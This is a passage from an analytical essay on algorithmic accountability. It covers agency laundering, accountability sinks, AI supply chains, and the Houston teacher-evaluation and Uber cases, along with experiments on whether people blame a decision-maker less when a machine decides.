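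Ordinary delegation can look almost identical. In a variant called "Democratic Chair", the chair also wants to abolish the subject and knows how any full committee would vote, but she sets one up because she believes departments should govern themselves. She only has to explain why she formed the committee, and she can do so truthfully.

Laundering also differs from a responsibility gap. Another of Matthias's examples is a toy that learns its way around a new home and injures a child. Matthias looks at the toy's movement, which nobody could have predicted, but Rubel and colleagues look at what the manufacturer did earlier. They imagine that it sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over. That might be careless, but the manufacturer launders its agency when it then says that nobody could have anticipated the injury because the learning process was opaque. The claim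 hides its decision to sell the toy.

So claiming a responsibility gap can be a way to hide one's own responsibility. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real gaps exist. Their argument doesn't refute Matthias, but it does mean that a manufacturer who claims a gap should first have to explain how it tested the system and why it sold it.

### Uber's prompts to drivers

Uber, the ride-hailing company, stands between drivers who want well-paid fares and passengers who want a car quickly and cheaply. It needs enough drivers on the road, so its app uses several methods to encourage them to work. Rubel and colleagues think that one of these methods launders Uber's agency and that others, which look much the same on a phone screen, do not.

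Rubel and colleagues do not think Uber hides its responsibility when it sends drivers reminders or queues their next passengers. The app might tell a driver that she is close to her goal of earning $50 this shift, or offer her the next passenger before she has dropped off the current one, much as a video site starts the next episode. Some drivers find this manipulative, but Uber's role is clear enough, and a spokesperson described both practices to *The New York Times* as ways to encourage driving. Rubel and colleagues allow that their verdict could change if the app were so addictive that driving was no longer really the driver's own decision.

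The other kind of prompt concerns surge pricing, the higher fares that Uber charges when many people want rides and few drivers are working. The app predicts a surge, on New Year's Eve for example, and invites drivers to come out for it, which makes the surge less likely. Suppose 500 people will want a ride at midnight, 400 drivers plan to work, and fares rise only when passengers outnumber drivers. Uber's prompt brings out another 150 drivers. With 550 drivers working there is no surge, so everyone who came out for the higher fare gets the normal one. The passengers benefit, and the drivers are the losing side.

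Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues call this explanation inadequate. Uber designed the pay system, defined what a surge was, made the forecast and sent the prompt. A driver stuck in Times Square with an ordinary fare is complaining about those things rather than supply and demand.

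This seems right about the surge prompts, but the contrast with the reminders is less well supported. It depends partly on Uber having been open with a newspaper, but an explanation should reach the people who are owed it, and most drivers wouldn't look for one there. If a remark to a reporter is enough, Uber might also have been cleared of laundering over the surge prompts by telling a reporter how they dampen surges, even though the drivers in Times Square would have been no better informed.

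### The Houston teachers

In Houston, teachers wanted to keep their jobs, while the school district wanted to dismiss its least effective teachers, at least partly for the sake of the pupils. According to Courthouse News, the district licensed EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS, in 2011. EVAAS compares the test results of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course, and the resulting "value-added" score is supposed to show how much the teacher contributed.

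In the first three years, the district got rid of 20% to 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reported that the scores were a significant part of teachers' evaluations until 2016, and that neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated them.

The district also refused to correct mistakes. In a published list of frequently asked questions, it explained that changing one teacher's information would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might alter every other teacher's report. This created another conflict, between a teacher with a wrong score and both the district's budget and the teacher's colleagues. The district itself, not a learning machine, decided in advance that the teacher would lose, and it put its reasons in writing.

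Rubel and colleagues find all five conditions here. The district was responsible for hiring and firing, and it used EVAAS in deciding whom to fire. It defended the system as a reliable measure of student progress, which is different from a teacher's contribution to that progress. The American Statistical Association said in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores used in such systems, and that the resulting rankings are unstable even under the best conditions. By talking about what EVAAS measured well, the district drew attention away from its decision to dismiss people over something they mostly didn't control.

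They add that the dismissed teachers probably weren't ineffective. The statistics show only that the district had little basis for calling them ineffective, since an unreliable score can't prove that a teacher was good either.

The teachers' union and a group of teachers sued in 2014. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas treated the use of private algorithms to dismiss public school teachers as a new question in its circuit. The court said the difficulty was the tension between a company's understandable secrecy about its algorithm and the constitutional right to due process.

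The court allowed the teachers' due process claim to continue past summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides which claims need a trial. Rubel and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the court agreed that the district had violated the teachers' rights. The National Education Policy Center describes the outcome more accurately as a finding that the teachers had legitimate claims.

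The two sides settled in October 2017, and the district agreed to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. It had already ended its contract with SAS the year before, according to *Houston Schools Must Face Teacher Evaluation Lawsuit*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement would end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's due process standards. This helped teachers who might have been dismissed next. But because the case was settled, the district never had to justify at trial relying on scores it couldn't check.

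### When "the algorithm decided" is laundering

Suppose someone at the invented platform tells a user, "The algorithm decided to remove your post." Whether this is agency laundering depends on who says it. A support worker reading from a script has no say over the threshold, so she isn't laundering her own agency, but the company that wrote the script may be laundering its agency through her.

The manager who asked for 90% of violations is a better candidate. The removal policy is his job, and he could have learned about the wrongful removals by asking the analyst. The classifier must also have played a real part. If a moderator had taken the post down by hand, the sentence would be a lie. The manager must present the software as fit to make such decisions, which he can do just by treating its output as final. His words must also leave the user unaware that a person chose the target, and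 he must not follow them with a fuller explanation.

If the deployer goes on to say, "We set it to catch 90% of violations, knowing that one removal in three would be a mistake," he isn't hiding his responsibility. The user may be furious, but now knows who made the decision.

The Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis shows how much a judge's explanation matters. Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting, COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him in the maximum range. Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering, because the judge also gave his own reasons, based on Loomis's conduct and history. If he had written only that he agreed with COMPAS, he would have laundered his agency even if the sentence was correct. The Wisconsin Supreme Court later held that courts may not use the scores to decide whether or how long to imprison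 someone, and that any use of them needs support from independent factors.

They admit that the judge might have been confabulating. The score might have persuaded him, and he might have come up with the other reasons afterwards. An outsider can check that a decision-maker has given reasons, but it is much harder to check that those reasons led to the decision.

### Laundering without meaning to

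Most deployers probably aren't schemers like the department chair. Rubel and colleagues leave open how intentional laundering must be, though they think their definition allows for inadvertent laundering.

Their example of the two chairs seems to suggest otherwise. Both chairs want and foresee the same result, so the only obvious difference is motive, but their explanations also differ in how well they fit the facts. If each says, "I set up a committee because the department should decide," the democratic chair has given her real reason and the schemer has left hers out. If the fault lies in that mismatch, an honest person can launder too, by giving an account that happens to omit the reasons that mattered.

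Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that people often hide the deployer's responsibility while trying to be helpful. They explain an opaque system in simple, human terms so that the person affected can understand it, but this makes the system sound like an agent and leaves the person less able to seek recourse from anyone who could provide it. A caseworker might tell a claimant that "the system looked at your history and thought you were high risk." The claimant will then try to prove that she isn't high risk instead of asking who decided that people above a certain score should lose their payments.

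An explanation can be simple without hiding the agency's responsibility. "We stop payments to everyone who scores above 70, and you scored 74" is about as short, and it makes clear to the claimant that the agency set the cutoff. Cooper and colleagues accept that people can scapegoat a computer either strategically or inadvertently. Intent should affect how harshly anyone judges the caseworker, but the claimant is just as stuck. Once claimants have complained that an explanation sends them to the wrong place, an agency that keeps using it can no longer say that it meant well.

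Intent is harder to judge in an organisation, because different people may carry out the relevant acts. At the invented platform, the manager set the target and the engineers installed the classifier. Someone in communications described the classifier as objective, and a support team wrote the message that left out the target. Together they meet all five conditions, but perhaps no one person does, and none of them set out to hide anything.

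Rubel and colleagues reply that people do hold groups responsible and sensibly attribute reasons to them. They add that if a group's responsibility reduces to that of its members, then the members have laundered their agency. That second reply doesn't work for the platform, because each member did only part of the laundering. Anyone who says the platform laundered its agency therefore has to treat the platform itself as the agent. This isn't very strange, since the platform also owns the classifier and signs the messages.

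Rubel and colleagues use Facebook as their real example. In 2017, reporters at ProPublica found that its advertising system offered an antisemitic category with more than 2,200 members, and suggested further categories to make the audience bigger. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues do not doubt this, but they still say Facebook laundered its responsibility, because it had chosen to sell advertising with as little human checking as possible and owed an explanation of that choice. If Facebook was merely negligent, it laundered less responsibility.

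### When the deployer can't see inside the product

Houston's district had an excuse that Facebook lacked, because it hadn't built the system and SAS wouldn't show it the formula. Rubel and colleagues define moral responsibility as requiring access to the relevant information. A deployer that really can't find out how a product works might therefore not meet the first condition of the charge.

Deployers now commonly rely on models that another company runs. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe systems in which a company sends data over the internet to a vendor's model and gets back a result. The vendor keeps the model on its own computers and can change or withdraw it. Its customers usually can't examine the model, and the vendor often doesn't know what they use it for.

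Cobbe and colleagues give the example of exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. The university wants to catch cheats, and the student wants to sit the exam without being accused. Suppose the software flags an honest student because the underlying model recognises faces like hers poorly. The university chose to monitor the exam, the software company chose how to use the recognition results, and Amazon built the model. Cobbe and colleagues say that typically no one actor controls the whole chain. Each can see its immediate partners and perhaps one step further, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". Often nobody knows enough about both the model and its use to judge the risks.

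A review of their paper in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, concludes that it may be impossible to tell which firm, or even which combination of firms, caused a given output. Language models make this harder because each company in a chain can attach its own standing instructions, called system prompts. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only the prompts it wrote. A deployer could therefore be unaware that a supplier had told the model whose interests to favour.

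This is a serious objection to the view that the deployer is always responsible for the result. It is a weaker defence of any particular deployer, because deployers often choose not to know. Rubel and colleagues judge a deployer by whether it could have found out under reasonable conditions. The university could ask for error rates before signing a contract, and try the software on volunteers. The Houston district may have had no way to see the formula, but it knew this and could have declined to dismiss anyone based on it.

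Several organisations can also each have to answer for their own part. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing what the organisation using the system owes. SAS would have to answer for how it calculated the scores, and the district for using them to fire people and refusing to correct them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that firms instead tend to take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. An engineer interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined AI developers saying that they were just using someone else's component. Developers who say this may have a fair answer about how the component works, but they still haven't explained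 why they chose it.

People also made the arrangement between the firms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) treats supply chains as contractual and economic structures and examines how they enable or block redress. A contract could require the vendor to explain individual results to anyone who loses a job over them, but many contracts do nearly the opposite. Cobbe and colleagues found vendors reserving the right to change or cancel their services at will while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when customers use them. This is an online form of Nissenbaum's ownership without liability.

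Small deployers have little bargaining power, since they usually have to accept the vendor's terms or do without the system, and the market is concentrating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They can still refuse the system, at least where people did the job before. But a rule that always held the deployer responsible would suit vendors well. Cobbe and colleagues warn that holding only the customers accountable for a system's design can shield the companies that control and profit from it. A vendor that says "our customers decide how to use the scores" may be using the deployer to obscure its own responsibility.

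A deployer can also avoid laundering its responsibility just by being blunt. The Houston district could have written to each teacher: "We don't know how this score was calculated, we won't correct it if it's wrong, and we have decided to dismiss you because of it." That letter would not have hidden the district's responsibility, but the teacher would still have lost the job with no way to check the score.

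## The view that organisations, not software, decide whether anyone answers

The Houston district refused to correct wrong scores because its staff had adopted a policy against doing so. A district that relied on classroom inspectors could have adopted the same policy, and its teachers would have been just as unable to get wrong scores corrected. On the third view, it is usually the organisation that decides whether complaints reach someone who can act on them, and it can block them with a computer, a rule book or a receptionist.

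### Accountability sinks

The economist Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, calls these arrangements "accountability sinks" in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*. A sink must stop the affected person's feedback from changing how the system operates, Davies explains in a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*. People can still complain, but their complaints go into what Davies, quoted in *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies* (2024), calls "a handy sink".

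One of his examples is a passenger whom an airline bumps from a flight in favour of someone with more frequent-flyer points. The gate attendant can't reverse the decision, and company policy doesn't let the passenger speak to anyone who can. The airline had a clear rule for choosing between the two passengers, but the loser can't argue about the rule with anyone who has power over it.

Another example involved no computer. In April 1999, a KLM flight from Beijing brought 440 pet squirrels to Amsterdam without import papers. The airline couldn't forward them to the customer in Athens, and nobody was able to send them back. The Dutch agriculture ministry ordered their destruction, and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. KLM later called the order unethical. It said its employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying, but had made an "assessment mistake".

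Davies thinks the only safeguard was a vague expectation that staff would disobey an order if the results looked grotesque enough. He doubts anyone had told staff this, and points out that people who work in sheds don't usually have the authority to overrule the government. Whoever wrote the rule was not there when the squirrels arrived, and seems to have meant it mostly as a threat to make importers careful about paperwork.

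*Accountability sinks*, an essay by a former Google engineer, reprints both of these stories and adds one about an unnamed credit company. The company's cards had room for 24 characters, and some applicants had longer names. When employees raised this, the business team decided to reject those applicants because there were too few to justify redesigning the card. The applicants never learned why they were rejected. The business team made this trade-off deliberately, and a computer that later enforced the limit would only have been carrying out that decision.

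Davies describes sinks in two ways that don't quite match. In a 2025 Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense*, he defines a sink as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". But a decision with an owner can still be a sink in his other sense, a break in feedback, for example if a named director signs a benefits rule and never sees a complaint about it. Conversely, a platform might program its threshold to rise automatically whenever more appeals succeed, so that complaints change the system although nobody owns the new number. Its users might get their posts back but still have nobody to explain the setting. Davies told Salon that the feedback link needs rebuilding more than accountability as such.

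He also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This seems right about the gate attendant, but it is too strong, because the ministry could still explain its order even though nobody can now change what happened to the squirrels. The law works better if changing a decision includes changing the rule behind it.

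Davies's boldest hypothesis is that modern organisations tend to restructure themselves so that less personal responsibility attaches to what they do, until a crisis results. *The end of accountability* (New Statesman, 2024), a review of the book, quotes this from the book's opening and notes that Davies quickly softens it. He probably has to, because the hypothesis sets no time limit. If people at an agency still answer for their decisions, a defender can always say that the agency hasn't finished restructuring.

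The hypothesis doesn't require anyone to scheme. McCay's *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"* quotes Davies as saying that a system has no incentives but does have "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". For example, if managers get into trouble for inconsistent decisions but never for rigid ones, they will probably keep adding rules, even if none of them wants to avoid the public.

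Davies set out to write about how bad managers were, but he told Salon that "an attack of intellectual honesty" delayed the book by about a year. He had realised that nobody could run a modern economy if individuals had to take every decision personally and answer for it. People also want some decision-makers, such as judges, to follow a written policy whatever they feel about the case. So a sink doesn't prove that anyone has done something wrong. The airline may have good reasons for not letting gate attendants choose who flies, but it has less excuse for making sure that the people who wrote the policy never hear from the passengers.

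### Discretion moves to the people who write the software

If organisations decide whether anyone answers to the losing side, we should be able to observe one removing the link between its officials and the people they decide against. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how two Dutch agencies did this over several decades.

Officials at the student grants department once judged each applicant individually. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. In one case they decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. From 1986 the computer decided alone, and a person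 looked at the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

The discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into code. They had to define vague terms and choose between possible readings of a rule. For instance, they built into the grants algorithm an interpretation of the travel expenses rules that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis regard these people as the new policymakers and ask who they answer to. Politicians had approved the legal changes and the spending on computers, but never openly debated whether the whole transformation was a good idea.

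This only partly supports the third view, because each round of automation left officials less room to consider the individual student. An organisation that automates one step has to standardise the steps before it.

The other case, speeding fines, shows more clearly that the software did not require every change that came with it. Until 1990, a Dutch driver could plead with the police officer, then the prosecutor and finally a judge, all of whom could take the circumstances into account. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency posted a fixed fine. Drivers had been able to get a reduction by proving that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law ended this. A camera can't notice a missing sign, but the legislature could have kept the defence and let a prosecutor hear it on appeal. The agency also chose to leave its telephone number off the penalty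 notices at first, because it thought the public shouldn't be able to contact it.

The girl who could sew would have little reason to miss the old system. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that decisions were legally much sounder when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors came when the system supported only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. But an official who can't consider special circumstances may also treat people arbitrarily, by being too rigid.

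Their remedies are meant to restore the link without bringing back the old officials. A hardship clause would let people raise facts that the code ignores, though it would help only one claimant at a time. Panels of affected people could suggest changes to the system. Parliament could review how an agency proposed to turn a new law into software, which could change the rule for everyone. The agency could also publish its decision trees online.

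Two agencies are too few to show how common this pattern is. Bovens and Zouridis also limit their argument to large organisations that process thousands of routine cases under detailed rules. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later applied the same label to organisations that use data science to optimise their interventions.

### Delegating a decision to avoid blame

Organisations might cut the link by accident, while pursuing efficiency. The political scientist Christopher Hood suggests a more deliberate reason: officials arrange their work to avoid blame. Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, distinguish three ways of doing this. Officials can delegate the job or otherwise limit their formal responsibility ("agency strategies"), adopt procedures that remove discretion ("policy strategies"), or make excuses and spin the story ("presentational strategies").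 Officials can make excuses after something goes wrong, but they have to set up delegation and fixed procedures beforehand.

An agency that buys a scoring system from a vendor gets both kinds of advance protection from blame, because the vendor has done part of the job and staff no longer exercise judgment. But it could get the same protection by hiring a contractor and handing over a rule book. Massey, reviewing Hood's book *The Blame Game*, says that devolved responsibilities and numerical targets give senior policymakers a "veneer of deniability" when their own decisions about budgets or training have contributed to a disaster.

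Delegation doesn't always protect ministers from blame, however. Hood and colleagues followed about 100 days of newspaper coverage after each of two failures in British school-leaving exams. In Scotland in 2000, some 16,700 candidates had missing or incorrect results. In England in 2002, a row over grade boundaries led to a regrading that raised 1,945 candidates' overall grades. England's ministers had delegated more, so they had more people to blame, but they survived no better than Scotland's. The education secretary, Estelle Morris, blamed the exam regulator and sacked its head, but she resigned about four weeks later.

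Presentational strategies had mixed results too. In England, two of the minister's early rebuttals preceded more blame in the next day's papers. Most of the responses that preceded less blame included an apology or a remedy. In Scotland, nothing the minister did had a detectable effect.

Two scandals are weak evidence about delegation in general, and Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, gives examples on both sides. Voters still seem to have blamed politicians for drinking water problems after the privatisation of water in England and Wales. But in a poll about a crisis on the privatised railways, 80% said the track company should take the blame.

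Even when delegation fails to protect a minister, most people on the losing side may not benefit. The exam failures threatened the university places of thousands of teenagers at once, and the prime minister's son was among those taking the English exams. Someone who loses housing benefit because of a badly chosen cut-off is unlikely to get 100 days of press coverage.

Motives are also hard to establish. In a review of Hood's *The Blame Game* that shares the book's title, Boerbaitz points out that an official who delegates to experts may want to escape blame or may think the experts will do the job better. Hood replies that the motive doesn't always matter, since a reorganisation can both deflect blame and improve the work. That is reasonable as a judgment on the reorganisation, but it means that a deployer's purchase of software is, on its own, poor evidence of a wish to escape blame.

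### What software lets an outsider check

If organisations decide whether anyone answers, they could also use software to make themselves easier to challenge. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this. It covers American discrimination law and screening decisions, such as choosing among candidates for jobs or college places.

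Suppose a company hires fewer women than men for its sales team. If a manager chose the staff, an investigator can ask why, but the manager may lie. The manager may also not know, because people are often unaware of the reasons for their choices and come up with explanations afterwards.

If the company used machine learning, there are two programs to examine. One, the "trainer", takes past data and an objective, such as finding the people who will bring in the most revenue, and produces the other, the "screener", which scores each applicant. An investigator with access to both can look for the source of the gap in several places:

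- the objective, since some other measure of a good salesperson might favour women more
- the information about applicants that the company gave the screener
- the past data, which may reflect earlier discrimination
- differences between the applicants that arose before they applied

The investigator can also change one fact about an applicant, run the screener again and see whether the score changes. No one can do this with a manager, who can't forget the first application and judge the second afresh. The test is incomplete because a screener that ignores gender may still use information that correlates with it, which is one reason to examine the objective and the data as well.

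Kleinberg and colleagues don't think anyone can find all this out by reading the code. They say it is mathematically impossible to work out in general what an algorithm will do without running it. They argue that the investigator doesn't need to read the code, because experiments on the inputs and outputs are enough.

The same method works for trade-off settings. An auditor at the invented platform could run every post through the classifier at both settings and list those it removes at only one setting. The list would show that 80% of the permitted posts removed at the strict setting would have stayed up at the lenient one, and the platform could tell the people who wrote them. No one could produce that list if human moderators had removed the posts after being told to "be a bit stricter".

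Kleinberg and colleagues think this precision forces organisations to be more explicit about their trade-offs. In earlier work on New York courts, they estimated that an algorithm could in principle jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. Once a city has these figures, someone has to choose how to use the gain, for example by jailing fewer people with no more crime, or by jailing as many people as before and having less crime.

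### Points for a donated lung

In organ allocation in the United States, the people in charge do publish the trade-off. Patients who need a lung compete for the few that become available. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, the national body that writes the rules, has a computer rank the candidates for each lung by a score out of 100, using a system it introduced in March 2023.

| What earns points | Maximum |
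|---|---|
| Being likely to die soon without a transplant | 25 |
| Being likely to survive for years after one | 25 |
| Joining the list before the age of 18 (20), or having once donated an organ (5) | 25 |
| Having a blood type, height or immune system that makes a match hard to find | 15 |
| Being easy to get the lung to | 10 |

A child gets 20 points for age alone, while medical urgency is worth at most 25. An adult who loses a donor lung to a teenager in less urgent need may think this is wrong, but can at least look up the number and object to it, whereas users of the invented platform had no such number.

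People can also object to the rules. Committees that include transplant doctors and patients draft changes, the network asks the public for comments, and its board votes. Critics can write to the federal health secretary, who oversees the network, or go to court. In November 2017, a 21-year-old woman in New York sued over a rule that offered lungs first to patients in the donor's local area, even if someone sicker was waiting just across the boundary. Within days, the network replaced the local areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. When it planned a similar change for livers, hospitals and patients who expected their areas to lose livers sued too, many of them from the South and Midwest. The change took effect anyway in 2020.

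The network also monitors the results. A few months after the lung score took effect, it found that patients with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than it had intended, and it changed the points for blood type that September. A patient who thinks the score understates their urgency can ask their doctors to apply to a review board for an exception. Complaints can therefore affect both a patient's score and the formula.

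This is still an unusually favourable case. Hospitals and organised patient groups are better placed to comment on a draft policy than someone struggling to breathe. The formula also ranks only people already on the waiting list. Each transplant hospital uses its own judgment about whom to add, so a patient whom every hospital turns away never gets a score to dispute.

### Where inspection fails

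Most deployers don't publish their weights, and Kleinberg and colleagues' method is useless without access. They acknowledge this and call for laws requiring organisations to store the training data and every other component of an algorithm for examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. In Houston, trade secrecy denied access even to the district. The vendors that Cobbe and colleagues describe can change or withdraw a model whenever they like, so the version that turned someone down may no longer exist by the time an investigator wants to rerun it. Deployers could insist on contracts that preserve old versions, but those that expect lawsuits have an obvious reason not to.

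Discrimination law gives some people on the losing side a right to demand records in court. A user who merely thinks a moderation threshold is too strict may have no such right, even if the threshold would be easy to test.

Publishing a formula doesn't guarantee that the loser can check it. The table of points for lungs is simple, but the points for urgency come from a statistical model that combines many medical measurements. A patient can understand that urgency is worth up to 25 points without being able to check why they got only 6. Bovens and Zouridis hoped that both citizens and interest groups would examine published decision trees. Interest groups are probably more likely to do so, though this works best for people who have a group to speak for them.

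Software also applies one setting to every case. Suppose 100 caseworkers each handle 1,000 claims a year, and one misreads a rule. At most 1,000 claimants suffer, and some may do better if they apply again and get a different caseworker. If a programmer misreads the rule, the software can repeat the mistake across all 100,000 claims, as happened on a larger scale in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The organisation still decides whether anyone answers, but for far more people. A Working Library similarly describes AI as an escalated and expanded version of something that large organisations were already good at.

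Scale does have one advantage for the losing side. The caseworker's 1,000 claimants may never learn that they have anything in common, but 100,000 people with an identical complaint are easier to notice and can bring a case together. When the Dutch court rejected the designers' reading of the travel rules, one correction to the code could in principle fix the problem for every student, whereas a ruling against a single official in the 1960s would not have reached so many people.

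### When shielding people from blame helps

Fear of blame can stop an organisation from learning what went wrong, so more personal blame is not always better, although the third view can make it sound that way. On 1 February 1991, Robin Lee Wascher, an air traffic controller in Los Angeles, cleared a jet to land on a runway where she had told a smaller plane to wait. The collision killed 35 people. Wascher worked out what had happened, went back to the control tower and told her supervisors which plane she thought the jet had hit. Nobody punished her, and she later gave federal investigators a full account.

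*Accountability sinks*, the former Google engineer's essay, argues that this was the right way to treat her. She was an average controller working with faulty radar, poor visibility and distracting extra duties, and her colleagues said it could have happened to any of them. Replacing her would have left those problems in place, and punishing her might have driven out other experienced controllers. Google follows a similar principle when its services fail. Because people who expect punishment tend to hide problems, its engineers write "blameless postmortems", reports that look for the causes of a failure without accusing any person or team.

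Blame can also be useful. Massey reports Hood's view that fear of it discourages officials from bending safety rules or taking bribes. Wascher's case also differs from an accountability sink. Investigators shielded her from punishment so that information about the crash could reach people with the power to change how the airport worked. A sink may protect the employee just as well, but it keeps that information from reaching those people.

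Blameless reviews also suit accidents better than trade-offs. Google's reviewers start by assuming that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. That assumption is sensible for a crash, which nobody wanted, but more doubtful when a deployer knew that its setting would hurt some people and chose it because it benefited others. A blameless review of the invented platform might find that the manager, the analyst and the engineers had all acted in good faith. Unless the reviewers could also change the threshold, the platform would keep removing permitted posts at the same rate.

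## Whether people blame the deployer less when a machine decides

If an official hands a decision to software to avoid blame, people might direct their anger at the software, or they might be angrier with the official for not bothering to decide. Researchers have tested parts of this question in experiments, and their results seem to contradict one another.

### Choosing a machine to decide

Across two experiments, Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, had 5,639 people choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate the choice, some to another participant and others to an AI. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten, and those who delegated never learned which charity got the money.

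In the first experiment, with 800 participants who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Some participants in the first experiment chose which donation to destroy rather than which to make, but the share who delegated to the AI was not really different.

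People may prefer a machine because it relieves them of responsibility, or because they think it will choose well. In the first experiment, about the same number of people said they delegated to hand over responsibility whether the delegate was a person (12) or an AI (13), out of about 400 in each group. They made up 44% of those who delegated to a person but only 19% of those who delegated to the AI, because many more people delegated to the AI. Most of that difference in delegation came from the 30 people who said the AI would make a better decision, a reason only one person gave for delegating to a human.

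Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly an excuse. They had told participants nothing about how the AI worked, which left people free to believe whatever made delegating easier. In the second experiment, they made the donation hypothetical for half the participants. Real money raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. It also raised people's opinion of AI, though whether a charity gets $5 has no bearing on how capable AI is. Participants with an AI delegate rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it wasn't, while those with a human delegate gave AI 2.47 either way.

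That is decent evidence of self-justification, but the shift is less than a fifth of a point, and real money may also have made people think harder about what an AI could do. Participants who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI, but people who already feel little responsibility may be more willing to delegate.

Nobody in these experiments could punish the participants for their choice. The children who missed out never knew about it, so protection from their anger can't explain why the AI was attractive. A deployer who wants that protection needs other people to be lenient too.

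### Punishing someone who delegated

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) let the affected person respond. Their 149 participants, at a German university, each solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

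The computer picked one of the ten answers, and the other participant earned extra money only if it was correct. That person could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, or €4, and set an amount in advance for each possible case. After a bad outcome, the average adjustments were:

| Available delegate | Chooser used own answers | Chooser delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | +7.29 | +8.26 |
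| Algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 |

All four averages are rewards, so "lighter punishment" means a bigger bonus. When the outcome was bad, choosers who had delegated to the algorithm got about 44 cents more than those who had decided themselves, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made no significant difference, and when the outcome was good, neither did delegating to a person or the algorithm.

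This is the most direct evidence that a machine can shield the person who delegates to it, but it is limited. Feier and colleagues made four such comparisons, and one of them had a p-value just under the usual 5% cut-off. They also tested the two rows of the table separately, which doesn't establish that the 4.43-unit gap with an algorithm is significantly larger than the 0.97-unit gap with a person.

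Participants didn't seem to exploit the leniency. In the algorithm group 56.2% delegated, compared with 46.1% in the human group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). But 149 people are too few to reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points, which is about what Hüholt and Szech found in both of their experiments. The number of puzzles participants thought they had got wrong was a better predictor of whether they delegated, and doubting your own answers is a good reason to let someone else's count.

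The experiment also involved no conflict of interests. A wrong answer cost the affected person money without giving it to anyone else, so it was more like a malfunction than a trade-off. People might be less forgiving if the machine gave their money to a rival.

### Following advice from software

Many officials take advice from software but make the final decision themselves. In preregistered surveys of Americans, researchers tested whether this protects them from blame. Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others an algorithm, a probation officer or both give advice, which the judge either follows or rejects.

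In the first two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, respondents blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about 9% of the scale. They also blamed the judge about 6% more for rejecting its advice. In a further sample of 1,423 people, both differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Using the algorithm didn't detectably reduce blame for the judge in any sample, even though respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation.

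One possible reason is that people expect a judge to decide for himself. Respondents who thought the judge should have relied more on his own judgment also blamed him more, though the researchers caution that this part of their analysis is not very robust.

The victim in this story is the pedestrian, but the software could instead have harmed a driver by persuading the judge to jail someone who would never have reoffended. A realistic story can't present that as a known mistake, because nobody finds out what a jailed person would have done. So the surveys measure blame for decisions that were too lenient, and people might react differently to ones that were too harsh.

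*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary from MIT, covers apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, and the reduction was about as large when a human adviser had contributed instead. The summary gives no sample size or effect size, so it deserves less weight than the judge surveys.

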